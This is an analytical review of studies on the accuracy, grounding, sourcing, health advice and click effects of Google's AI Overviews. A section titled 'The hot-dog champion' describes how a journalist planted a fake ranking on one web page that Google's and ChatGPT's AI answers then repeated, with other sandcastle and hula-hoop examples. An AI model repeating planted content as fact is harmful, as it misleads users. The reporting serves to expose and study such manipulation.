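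They then used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into claims. Each claim had to state one fact and make sense on its own, so the model replaced words like "it" and "she" with names. An overview about the 2026 National Football League draft became 13 claims, with the dates and city in one, the venues in another, and a separate claim for each broadcaster except ESPN, which the model left out although the overview named it first. Omissions like this were the method's main weakness. Two people checked 100 overviews by hand and found 24 bad claims among 1,379, but 273 facts that the model had missed.

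The same model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels:

- Clear (84.6% of claims): a cited page directly supports the claim.
- Vague (4.4%): the pages support it only in broader or less precise terms.
- Ambiguous (1.4%): the cited pages contradict each other. One overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, and its sources gave both 2023 and 2024.
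- Incorrect (2.7%): a cited page contradicts the claim. An overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- Omitted (7.0%): none of the cited text mentions the claim. An overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the site AXS, which no cited page mentioned.

The 4.1% of claims that conflicted with a cited page were labelled Ambiguous or Incorrect. Including the omitted claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. Two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favourable to Google.

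The 11% is still probably too high, because the researchers skipped links to social media and video sites, which often block automated visitors. If those links supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The Climate category had the lowest share of supported claims, at 48%, largely because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Health had the highest, at 95%, but that category had only 74 overviews, and specialised health audits use harder questions.

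None of these percentages is an error rate, since Coachella tickets may well have been on sale at AXS. The audit measures only grounding.

### Why the grounding figures cannot be compared directly

The two audits seem to have reached different results for individual claims but similar results for whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, while Oumi found support for only 67%. Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, and Oumi found that 39% were correct and fully supported.

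The trending-search audit and Oumi's analysis found similar shares of fully supported overviews despite quite different rates of support per claim. This is mostly a coincidence, due to the overviews' different lengths. Those in the audit contained about 13 claims each, and Oumi's about three. A longer overview has more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each of 13 claims had an independent 89% chance of support, only 22% of overviews would be fully supported. (The actual figure is higher because unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews.) Three claims at 67% would give 30%.

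The disagreement over single claims has several possible causes, and neither audit can separate them. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, whereas Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. A fact two paragraphs below the highlighted passage would therefore count as supported only in Xu and colleagues' audit, which also accepted vague support. The choice of questions may matter too, because a trending search usually concerns something that many news sites have just covered, while an obscure SimpleQA fact may appear on very few pages.

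The better test depends on how people use the sources. Oumi's test more closely matches someone who follows a link, glances at the highlighted sentence and leaves. The full-page test suits a more patient reader, though few people would read all eight pages that the typical overview cited.

### How often an overview appears

Calculating the number of wrong answers from an error rate also requires the activation rate, and estimates of that rate differ even more than the grounding figures. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 13.7% for trending searches, or 16.0% if each repeated query is counted only once. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found a rate of 67% in the United States in late 2025, up from 42% for identical queries a year earlier.

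Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of queries. About two-thirds of the 11,372 queries that Aral and colleagues used were questions, many from collections that researchers had built for testing question-answering software. Fewer than 8% of the trending searches were questions, and half of the trending searches were about sports, where people often type just two team names. For questions alone, the activation rates are much closer, at 64.7% in the trending-search audit and 74% in the seven countries that Aral and colleagues followed for both years. Reweighted to Aral and colleagues' mix of questions and other searches, the trending-search audit's activation rate would be about 46%.

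How often overviews appear also varies with the wording and subject of the search. Xu and colleagues found them for 84% of searches beginning with "how" but only 48% of those beginning with "who". By subject, the rate ranged from 3.5% in Beauty and Fashion to 46% in Hobbies and Leisure. The rate for Politics was 7.5%, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, but the rate for Health was 27%.

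Google's caution can also change without notice. Aral and colleagues found overviews for 1% of Covid searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. They connect the increase with Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 against government pressure on platforms to remove misinformation. But they collected data only in the autumn of 2024 and from late August to November 2025, so they cannot tell when or why Google made the change. Overviews also became more common in every other category over the same period.

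### Errors per hour

The most repeated claim from the Times article is that Google produces tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation starts from Google's total number of searches, which Google (2025) puts at more than 5 trillion a year. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* mentions an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and got 57 million.

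But most searches may not produce an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that half of all searches do and estimated 616 million wrong answers a day. The table shows how much the hourly figure depends on this assumption.

| Share of searches with an overview | Origin of the share | Wrong overviews per hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No allowance for searches without an overview | 51 million |
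| 67% | Aral and colleagues, fixed queries, United States, 2025 | 34 million |
| 50% | Chandler, assumption | 26 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending queries, United States, 2026 | 7 million |

In the Pew Research Center's data on people's real browsing, overviews appeared on 18% of searches, which would give about 9 million. "Tens of millions" is right only if that share is at least 20%.

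The low estimate has weaknesses too. It applies an American rate for trending searches to the whole world, including countries where Google does not show overviews. Trending searches also leave out the long, unusual queries that people type only once, and long queries are more likely to get an overview. Among searches that were not questions, Xu and colleagues found that overviews appeared for 39% of those with six or more words and 10% of those with one word.

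The 9% is the least certain number in the calculation, because it comes from questions that OpenAI selected for being difficult. If only 1% of ordinary overviews were wrong, the figure in the bottom row of the table would fall to about 800,000 an hour. The 9% could also be too low, because Oumi did not count mistakes in the additional facts that an overview supplied. The totals count wrong answers, not people misled, so they include overviews that nobody read, and a wrong year for a museum opening counts the same as a wrong dose of medicine.

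A reasonable estimate is therefore from under a million to a few tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Even the low end is a large number, but the estimate is too imprecise to support an argument about whether Google's error rate is acceptable.

### Whether the cited sources are any good

Aral et al. and Xu et al. reached opposite conclusions about the quality of the sources cited in AI Overviews. Aral et al. found that overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary first-page results, based on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news and other media sites. But the service had rated only about a fifth of the domains, and Aral et al. counted its middle grade as low.

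Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. Sources in overviews averaged 0.73, and first-page results averaged 0.61. The score covered 60% of the overview links and 49% of the first-page links. Overview sources also scored higher when the researchers repeated the comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's grades for factual reporting, so the choice of ratings does not seem to explain the disagreement. A measure that rates news sites by how they link to one another showed no clear difference.

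The comparison depends more on which ordinary results are included. In the trending-search audit, half of the first-page links went to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14% of the links in overviews, and these platform links lowered the page's average score. The first ordinary result alone scored 0.78, higher than the overview's sources for the same searches, and the first three results were also slightly ahead. The overview had an advantage only over the first ten links or the whole page. A person who normally opens one of the top few results would gain nothing in source quality from the overview and might lose a little.

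The two groups also reached different conclusions about the variety of sites that overviews link to. Aral and colleagues found that overviews link more to the thousand most visited websites and less to small ones. In the trending-search audit, the ten most common sites accounted for 30% of the links in overviews but 55% of those in ordinary results, so the overviews in that audit spread their links more widely. The studies used different measures, queries and dates, so neither result refutes the other.

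Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, although Google says that overviews rest on top web results. These domains scored slightly better on quality than the others, but a reader cannot judge an overview's sources by looking at the results underneath it.

A cited site's reputation is only a rough guide to whether an overview is correct. Wikipedia is a respectable source, but its article on the Marley museum contained two different dates. Facebook made up 5% of the citations in the overviews Oumi rated correct and 7% in those it rated incorrect, a difference too small to help readers much in spotting errors.

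### The hot-dog champion

Random samples of searches reveal little about deliberate attempts to deceive the system. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain made one in February 2026, after a tip from the consultant Lily Ray, and described it in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. On a personal website with little traffic, he published an article that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked, though Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat it.

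In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a second invented article, about traffic police who were good with hula hoops. The interviewer searched for it during the interview and got an overview that praised an officer who did not exist.

Adriance answered that most such examples are searches nobody would really make, and that overviews use the same ranking and spam protections as the rest of Search. This answer has some merit, because no other page ranked journalists by hot-dog eating and the false article therefore had no competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title from Germain with a rival article, but failed. Germain explained that other pages had by then repeated the original claim, including the BBC's own report that it was false. The experiment shows that one page can be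 enough when nothing contradicts it, but not that one page can overturn a well-documented fact.

Many commercially useful questions have few independent answers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance. The alleged romance fraud in Oregon relied on planted material about a single person. Companies have always tried to trick search engines, but Germain points out that an ordinary result shows whose page it is. A reader who sees someone claim to be the best on their own website can tell that it is self-promotion, whereas an AI Overview repeats the claim as if Google were making it.

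Google changed the wording of its spam policy in May 2026. In a follow-up for the BBC, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), Germain quotes the company as calling the edit "a clarification, not any change in approach". That same week, a search specialist used the trick to make Google tell people he was good at building sandcastles. The policy is hard to enforce because planted text looks like ordinary advice. Search Engine Journal reports that researchers tried three defences: excluding user-generated pages, screening them with a language model, and checking the finished report for claims that did not hold up. None stopped the attack without making the results worse. The researchers had not tested the tools most people use, so Google may have better defences.

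### What to compare an overview with

The 9% error rate should be compared with that of the ordinary search results people used before, rather than with a perfect reference book. The Decoder raises the question of whether those results would have given people better information, which neither audit addresses.

OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and the automatic grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct, a little above the 91% for overviews. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 answers marked wrong and found that 15 were actually right and 28 exposed faults in the questions. The other 13 were real mistakes by the annotator, of which seven were incomplete answers and six contradicted the annotator's own source. By this count, a careful person gets just over 1% of the questions wrong and an overview gets between 6% and 9% wrong, depending on how many of the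 faulty questions counted against it.

That comparison favors the human annotator because OpenAI kept only questions on which two people had agreed and at least one AI model had failed. Questions that people had got wrong and models had got right would make the overview look better. The annotator was also answering questions as a job, which is different from casually looking something up.

For most searches, it is fairer to compare the overview with a hurried person using a page of links. That person would sometimes do worse, by opening a bad page or giving up. They might also have got the Marley question wrong, although someone who read the Wikipedia article could have noticed that it gave two dates, while the overview presented one of them as settled. Aral and colleagues summarise two randomised experiments in which people using AI-based search were about as accurate as people using ordinary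 search when the model was right, but tended to follow it when it was wrong.

To test this on AI Overviews, researchers would need to give the same questions to people with and without the overview, under the same time pressure, and grade what each person believed afterwards. Both Oumi and Xu et al. graded only the overviews' text. In Punwasi's search for the date of Hulk Hogan's death, someone without the overview would have started with the headline that appeared below it.

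## Health questions: errors, removals and audits

Health overviews were the best supported in Xu and colleagues' audit, but a well-supported answer can still be bad medical advice. In 2026, a newspaper investigation and a large academic audit both found serious faults in Google's health overviews.

### The answers that charities challenged

The Guardian published its investigation on January 2, 2026, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. British charities already knew about several of the answers the newspaper challenged. In March 2025, 70 health organisations met online to compare their findings, and they contributed examples to *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. The Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information, compiled that document in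 May 2025 with two cancer and end-of-life charities.

One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK considered this the opposite of the right advice. Many patients need those foods to keep their weight up, and those who lose too much may not be well enough for treatment. Anna Jewell, the charity's director of support, research and influencing, called the overview "completely incorrect" and potentially very dangerous, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*.

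Another overview answered the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with a list of numbers. The British Liver Trust said the numbers were right only for adult men, although normal values vary with sex, age and ethnicity. The overview cited three American pages and one Indian page, and the charity warned that standards in those countries could differ from British ones by up to a factor of 10. Even correct ranges could mislead readers. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results and might skip a follow-up appointment, while 20% of people with results outside the range have a healthy liver. Vanessa Hebditch, the charity's policy director, said in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* that a "liver function test" is a collection of different blood tests, so readers could easily compare their result with the wrong number.

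The Eve Appeal, a gynaecological health charity, searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests" and got an overview that listed the Pap test. That test looks for cell changes that could lead to cervical cancer and does not detect vaginal cancer, so a clear result could wrongly reassure a woman with symptoms. The answer and its sources changed each time the charity repeated the search, according to the Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries*.

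The mental health charity Mind looked at searches people might make when unwell. "I'm being spied on" produced overviews about identifying the spy and taking the matter seriously. That might help someone with a stalker, but Mind feared it would encourage the delusions of someone with psychosis. Another overview gave the length of a manic episode as a week, when a week is the minimum, and Mind thought this could put people off seeking help. Mind also reported that overviews regularly promoted very restrictive diets to people with eating disorders, including one with a single 500-calorie meal on some days.

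These faults have different causes. The liver figures probably came from real pages written for other countries, and the answer on mania dropped the words "at least". But the Lullaby Trust, a charity that advises on safe sleep for babies, found an overview that said it had helped a company develop a baby bed. It had never worked with the company and could not find the claim anywhere online, so this looks like a hallucination.

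The examples do not show how common such errors are, because the charities were looking for mistakes. The British Liver Trust (2026) reports that in a later survey, 49% of the forum's members had seen inaccuracies about their own subject in overviews. This figure does not measure how often overviews are wrong, because a member who had read a hundred accurate answers and one inaccurate one would count towards it.

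### What Google removed and what it defended

Google withdrew the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns* dates the first reports to January 11. Two days later, Gizmodo tried both searches and found short extracts from ordinary results instead (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, 2026). But "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the common abbreviation for liver function tests, still produced overviews, and Google said it was reviewing them. The vaginal cancer search also still produced an overview, but it no longer confused the two cancers when Tom's Guide checked.

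Google would not discuss individual removals. It said the vast majority of overviews were accurate and that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples. They found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. This suggests some of the information was inaccurate, but Google did not say which. The company also objected that many of the examples were incomplete, which made the context hard to judge.

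Google defended the pancreatic cancer answer in more detail. It said the overview accurately cited reputable sources, including Johns Hopkins University. It also said that the right advice on fat depends on the patient, and that the overview discussed different kinds of fatty food so readers could work out what applied to them. This is a good defence of the answer's use of sources but a weaker defence of its advice. If some patients need high-fat foods to stay well enough for treatment, a list of foods to avoid is risky even with a fuller explanation below it, especially as Google hides part of a long overview until the reader chooses to see more.

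Removing an overview for one wording of a question leaves the overviews for other wordings in place, and somebody has to notice the error first. The MS Society found by chance that an overview treated primary and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as successive stages, when they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The charity published a web page that answered the question directly, and the overview was then correct. The MS Society does not think charities can keep doing this for every mistake.

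By March 2026 Google had also quietly dropped "What People Suggest", a search feature that offered health tips from strangers, according to three people familiar with the decision, cited in KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*.

None of these cases involves an identified patient who followed the advice and came to harm. Such harm may be rare, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it either way. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and no independent researcher can measure the consequences. Researchers can still collect and grade the answers.

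### Two Google answers on the same page

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, Google's older form of answer, in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. A results page sometimes shows both, and if they conflict, the reader has a problem regardless of which is right.

The researchers took questions about pregnancy and baby care from a public collection of real Bing searches. They rewrote some of them in neutral, positive and negative forms, such as "is it safe" and "is it unsafe", for a total of 1,508 questions. When they ran these on Google in April 2025, overviews appeared for 84% and snippets for about a third. Both appeared for 322 questions, and human coders found the overview and snippet inconsistent with each other in 33% of these cases. Among the passages that Google highlights for quick reading, 41% were inconsistent.

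Only 1.8% of the full pairs were direct opposites. One overview described lunch meat as generally safe in pregnancy but recommended heating it, while the snippet described deli meat as unsafe. For feta cheese, the overview advised caution, while the snippet listed it as safe. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage, so a plain yes or no is not a good answer.

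Mismatched numbers were much more common, at 18.7%. Many of these would do little harm. For example, one overview said baby acne clears up in "a few weeks or months", while the snippet said a few days to a couple of weeks. The remaining 11.8% differed in other ways, such as the conditions they attached or how serious they made a risk sound. The 33% measures disagreement rather than error, because the coders did not check which answer was right, and an overview and a snippet can agree on something false.

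Advice to consult a health professional appeared in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. Hu and colleagues find these low rates worrying but acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need such advice. A parent who asks how long baby acne lasts may not need it. Most of the reworded questions asked directly about safety, and between 13% and 21% of the overviews for the reworded set said that consulting a professional was important, compared with at most 9% for any type of question in the main set. Most answers about safety in pregnancy still did not include that advice.

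The researchers also found 157 overviews in the code of the results page that were hidden from the user. About 16% of these had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and they contradicted the snippet more often. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. So Google was filtering out some bad answers after its model had written them, as Enge had suspected during the 2023 trial.

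Wording a question positively ("is it safe") or negatively ("is it unsafe") made no statistically significant difference to whether the overview stressed benefits or harms. But the result was close to the usual threshold for significance, and it comes from 118 sets of questions on one subject.

### Grading overviews as a doctor would

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) graded the answers themselves. The researchers took HealthBench, 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing chatbots, and kept the 3,611 that were in English and about a health problem. They ran these as Google searches between September 16 and 18, 2026. Overviews appeared for 96.4%, far more than the 27% Xu and colleagues found for trending health searches, probably because the HealthBench questions were detailed and not just a few keywords.

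Physicians wrote a separate scoring rubric for each conversation. Each rubric awards points for things a good answer should contain and deducts points for things it should not. An answer's score is its total points divided by the most it could earn.

Suppose someone asks whether leftover antibiotics will cure a cold. One real HealthBench criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Imagine that the rest of the rubric gives 5 points for listing symptoms that need a doctor and 3 for asking how long the cold has lasted, and deducts 8 for recommending the leftovers. An overview that contains only the statement about viral infections scores 7 out of 15, or 47%, even though it is accurate. If it also recommends taking the leftovers, the score falls to minus 1.

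The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points on average. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning symptoms. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, and false or misleading statements for 11%, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46% of the content was wrong.

The false statements are still more worrying. The rubrics for 2,065 of the overviews listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews, about 460 or 13% of all those graded, contained such a claim. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The true share could be higher, since the other rubrics listed no such claims and the physicians may not have foreseen every mistake. Of the 861 overviews given a broader check for factual errors,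 93.4% passed, so judging accuracy in general can miss a specific, important mistake.

AI Overviews did best on questions testing whether someone should seek urgent care. Of the 413 Overviews that answered these questions, 94.9% gave advice of appropriate urgency. About 21 did not, and mistakes on these questions could do the most immediate harm.

### Long questions and automatic graders

The questions had a median length of 31 words, and one had 899. About 1,400 of them came from conversations with several turns, and the researchers combined each person's messages into one search. Few people use Google like that, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer.

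| Measure | All questions | Single questions, 44 words or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with no source links | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| The same, low-risk questions | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| The same, high-risk questions | 17.6% | 7.5% |
| Cited statements supported, before correction | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| Points earned for accuracy and completeness | 39.3% | 39.6% |

Question length hardly affected the content scores, so it does not explain the poor marks, but it explains much of the difference in links between high-risk and low-risk questions. In the full set, overviews on high-risk questions were almost three times as likely to have no links as those on low-risk ones. Among the shorter questions, the gap was only about three percentage points. Agnoli and colleagues set the risk levels by grouping HealthBench's themes, rather than having a physician rate each question.

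The rubrics suit chatbots better than overviews. They give credit for asking about missing details, which a short summary at the top of a page is not designed to do, and longer answers tended to score slightly higher. This probably lowered the completeness score in particular. It does not excuse the harmful claims, which a short answer could have left out.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading, because there were 41,180 criteria to apply. In a check on 3,000 earlier chatbot answers, it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. But that check used only 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. The 22.2% figure, the most alarming of the study's main numbers, is also the least tested, because it depends on criteria written for individual questions, and nobody compared the grader with physicians on those.

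The check on sources used HallOumi, the type of model that Oumi had used for its own audit, and here the error is known to be an undercount of supported statements. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements that had a link and could be checked. Two people then read 100 statements between them and judged 67 supported. HallOumi had accepted 76.1% of those 67, and 9.1% of the 33 judged unsupported. If the true supported share is *p*, HallOumi should accept 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*) of all statements. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives a *p* of 56.7%. The plausible range is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction rests on only 100 statements.

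Even the top of that range is well below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues used simpler questions and accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to the particular statement. One unsupported answer was to a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the linked pages included that instruction. Another 20.8% of all text units in the overviews were factual claims with no link.

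The study's largest gap is that it did not grade the ordinary search results on the same rubrics. A hospital's web page might lose many of the same points, since its author wrote it for all patients, not to answer one person's question. The 38.2% figure shows that overviews fall well short of what physicians want from an answer, but it does not show that people would learn more by skipping them.

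### Where the health information comes from

Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' sources with the first five ordinary results. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results, although overviews with links had an average of 8.5 links each. They relied more than the top results did on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and public health services. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the top results but 4.7% of the overviews' sources, and Britain's NHS supplied 3.1% of the top results but 1.5% of the sources.

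The researchers also scored each page on six standard signs of a trustworthy health site. Ordinary results did slightly better than the overviews' sources on four and about the same on the other two. The clearest difference was in whether a page had an identifiable medical expert or institution behind it, which was true of 64% of ordinary results and 59% of the overviews' sources.

In the pregnancy audit, Hu and colleagues looked at links to the most frequently linked sites and rated 17% of those in the overviews as low in credibility, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. Most of the disagreement between this audit and that of Agnoli and colleagues probably comes from the choice of comparison, as it did in the general audits. Hu and colleagues counted ordinary links across the whole results page, where Reddit alone made up about 12%. Agnoli and colleagues counted only the top five and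 left out Reddit and Quora threads, which they could not read properly. As with trending searches, the overviews' sources were better than those on the page as a whole, but not better than the first few results.

### Why better-supported answers were not more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how closely an overview stuck to its sources and how good its medical answers were. The correlation between an overview's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the shorter questions, the correlation was 0.06. Overviews without links scored 40.4% and those with links 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

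The researchers suggest three explanations, which may all be partly true. The pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so following them closely does not help. The model may answer mainly from what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first and then find links to match. The last two would be hard to reconcile with Google's assurance that overviews are based on top web results. Researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without the search results to tell the explanations apart.

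The measurements may also be part of the reason. Overviews lost most of their points for leaving things out, such as warnings, and an omission cannot be rated as supported or unsupported. Both automatic graders also make mistakes, which tend to hide a weak relationship. The result therefore shows that the amount of support is no guide to an answer's overall quality, but it does not show that unsupported claims are as likely to be true as supported ones.

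Agnoli and colleagues still recommend teaching people to check overviews against their sources. Checking is useful for individual claims. A parent who opened the links about the head injury would have found that the pages didn't support the instruction to keep the child awake, and could have looked further. But readers can't learn from a link what both the page and the overview omit, and some overviews have no links.

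The Eve Appeal goes further, advising people to start with the NHS or another certified source and check what they find with their healthcare team. This gives them information that the overview did not select. It would have mattered most for the pancreatic cancer diet advice, which Google defended by saying that the links were sound. If they were, a patient who opened them would have found the advice confirmed, and would have needed a doctor or dietitian to learn that it could be wrong for them.

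## What people do when an AI answer appears

Audits grade the text of an AI overview, but an error does harm only if someone believes it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their audit of trending searches cannot show whether readers believe errors or look for corrections. Studies of behaviour have mostly counted clicks because software cannot record what readers believe.

### Pew's month of browsing records

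The best-known figures come from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. It analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They belonged to a panel recruited by home address, which gives a more representative sample than asking for volunteers online. Software on their devices recorded 91,121 visits to Google results pages. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview.

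| What the person did next | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to a site not listed on the page | about 65% | about 69% |

"Ending the session" meant leaving the browser for five seconds or more, so it would include someone who switched to a messaging app to pass on the answer. The 1% figure covers only the first three sources, the most that Google highlighted on a desktop screen at the time. Phone users might see no sources until they pressed "Show more".

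People word their Google searches differently depending on what they want, so the researchers checked whether wording explained the gap. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with each factor. The factors were whether an overview appeared, whether the query began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and how many words it had. The researchers also gave each panelist a separate starting point in the model so that a few habitual clickers could not distort the result.

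With those factors held constant, people's odds of clicking a result were roughly half as high when the page had an overview, and their odds of ending the session were about 60% higher. For queries that began with a question word, the odds of ending the session were only about 20% to 30% higher. Differences between people were larger still. A panelist one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average odds of clicking.

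### What the Pew figures can't settle

Pew's software recorded the addresses people visited in March but not what was on the results pages. The researchers collected those pages on April 10 and 11 and assumed they matched what people had seen. Some pages may have gained or lost an AI overview in between. Random errors of this kind make searches with and without an overview look more alike, so the real difference between them could be larger than reported.

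A result that someone clicked in March could also have dropped off the page by April. The method would then count the click as a visit to an unlisted site, which may be one reason Pew's click rates are so low. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis in which up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a website, so about a third did lead to one. Pew's percentages are more useful for comparing pages with and without overviews than for estimating how often people click.

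Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported. A more basic problem is that Google chooses which searches get an overview, and it favours those it expects to answer well. The regression treats "how long do eggs keep" and "how do courts divide pensions" alike because both are five-word questions with a noun and a verb, even though the first can be answered in one line and the second needs a long read. If overviews appear more often for questions like the first, people would click less on those results pages even without the overview. Chapekis and colleagues say their data can't support a causal claim.

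### Hiding the overview at random

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) removed the overview for some people and not others. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to install a Chrome extension. They planned for about 1,500 participants (registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, 2026), and 1,065 took part. Each participated for two weeks in January and February 2026.

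The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every overview as the page loaded and moved the results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

Random assignment permits a causal claim because the people in the first two groups were alike on average in age, habits and attitudes to AI, and they made similar searches. The extension could also detect when Google had produced an overview, even if it then hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without the overview, which Pew could not do. Few participants could have changed their behaviour to suit the experiment, because more than 95% in both groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

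The first draft, from April 2026, gives these averages for clicks on unpaid links to outside websites:

| Clicks per search | Control group | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The second row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved almost identically there. On pages where Google had produced an overview, displaying it reduced clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by 33%. Agarwal and Sen revised these figures in June to 39.8% and 34.5%. In the revised data, 73% of searches ended without a click when people saw the overview and 54% when they did not, so the overview changed the outcome of about one search in five.

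The table also helps answer the question Pew left open. In the control group, people clicked much less on pages with an overview (0.38) than on pages without one (0.63), the comparison Pew made. When overviews were hidden, most of that gap disappeared (0.61 against 0.66). The overview itself therefore caused most of the difference in this sample, and the type of question explained little. Overviews probably caused most of the gap Pew found, too, although Pew's data are from a year earlier, when Google showed overviews on fewer searches.

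### Who clicked less, and on what

The effect was concentrated in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, but they had fewer of these. They also found no clear effect when the overview appeared lower on the page. Google chooses the position, so this doesn't prove that moving an overview down would restore the clicks.

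AI Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 than among younger people, and more among those who had said beforehand that they were comfortable using AI tools. Prior trust in AI-generated information made a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

Google has argued that the clicks people still make after seeing an overview are of higher quality. If overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, hiding the overviews should have added many short visits. According to PPC Land, the revised paper compared how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds and how long they stayed, and found no meaningful difference between the groups. People therefore seem to be about as engaged during the visits that overviews prevent, which publishers count as lost income, as during other visits.

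People whose overviews were hidden searched about as often as the control group, though the estimate is consistent with anything from 22% fewer searches to 12% more.

### No gain in satisfaction

After the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic without measurably improving the user's experience. Google, by contrast, presents the feature as a convenience that people value.

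But the survey is a crude measure. Participants rated Google in general, and overviews appeared on only about two-fifths of searches. Saving a few seconds each time might not change anyone's rating, particularly when hardly anyone had noticed that the overviews were missing. The survey also didn't test what people had learned, so it can't show whether either group got better answers.

The AI Mode group was much less satisfied than the control group, scoring 1.14 points lower. It also clicked on outside sites less often, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53. Many people uninstalled the extension, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Those who most disliked AI Mode probably dropped out, so the real reaction may have been worse. But the experiment forced AI Mode on every search, which is a harsher test than Google's own design, where ordinary results are still available.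 The researchers treat this part of the experiment as exploratory.

### Where readers look

A person who doesn't click may still have read the whole page. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) measured this by using a camera to track the eyes of 36 people at a university laboratory in Melbourne. Each read ten short scenarios, such as wanting to know how much the average American gives to charity, and then used a copy of a Google results page with an AI overview above ten links.

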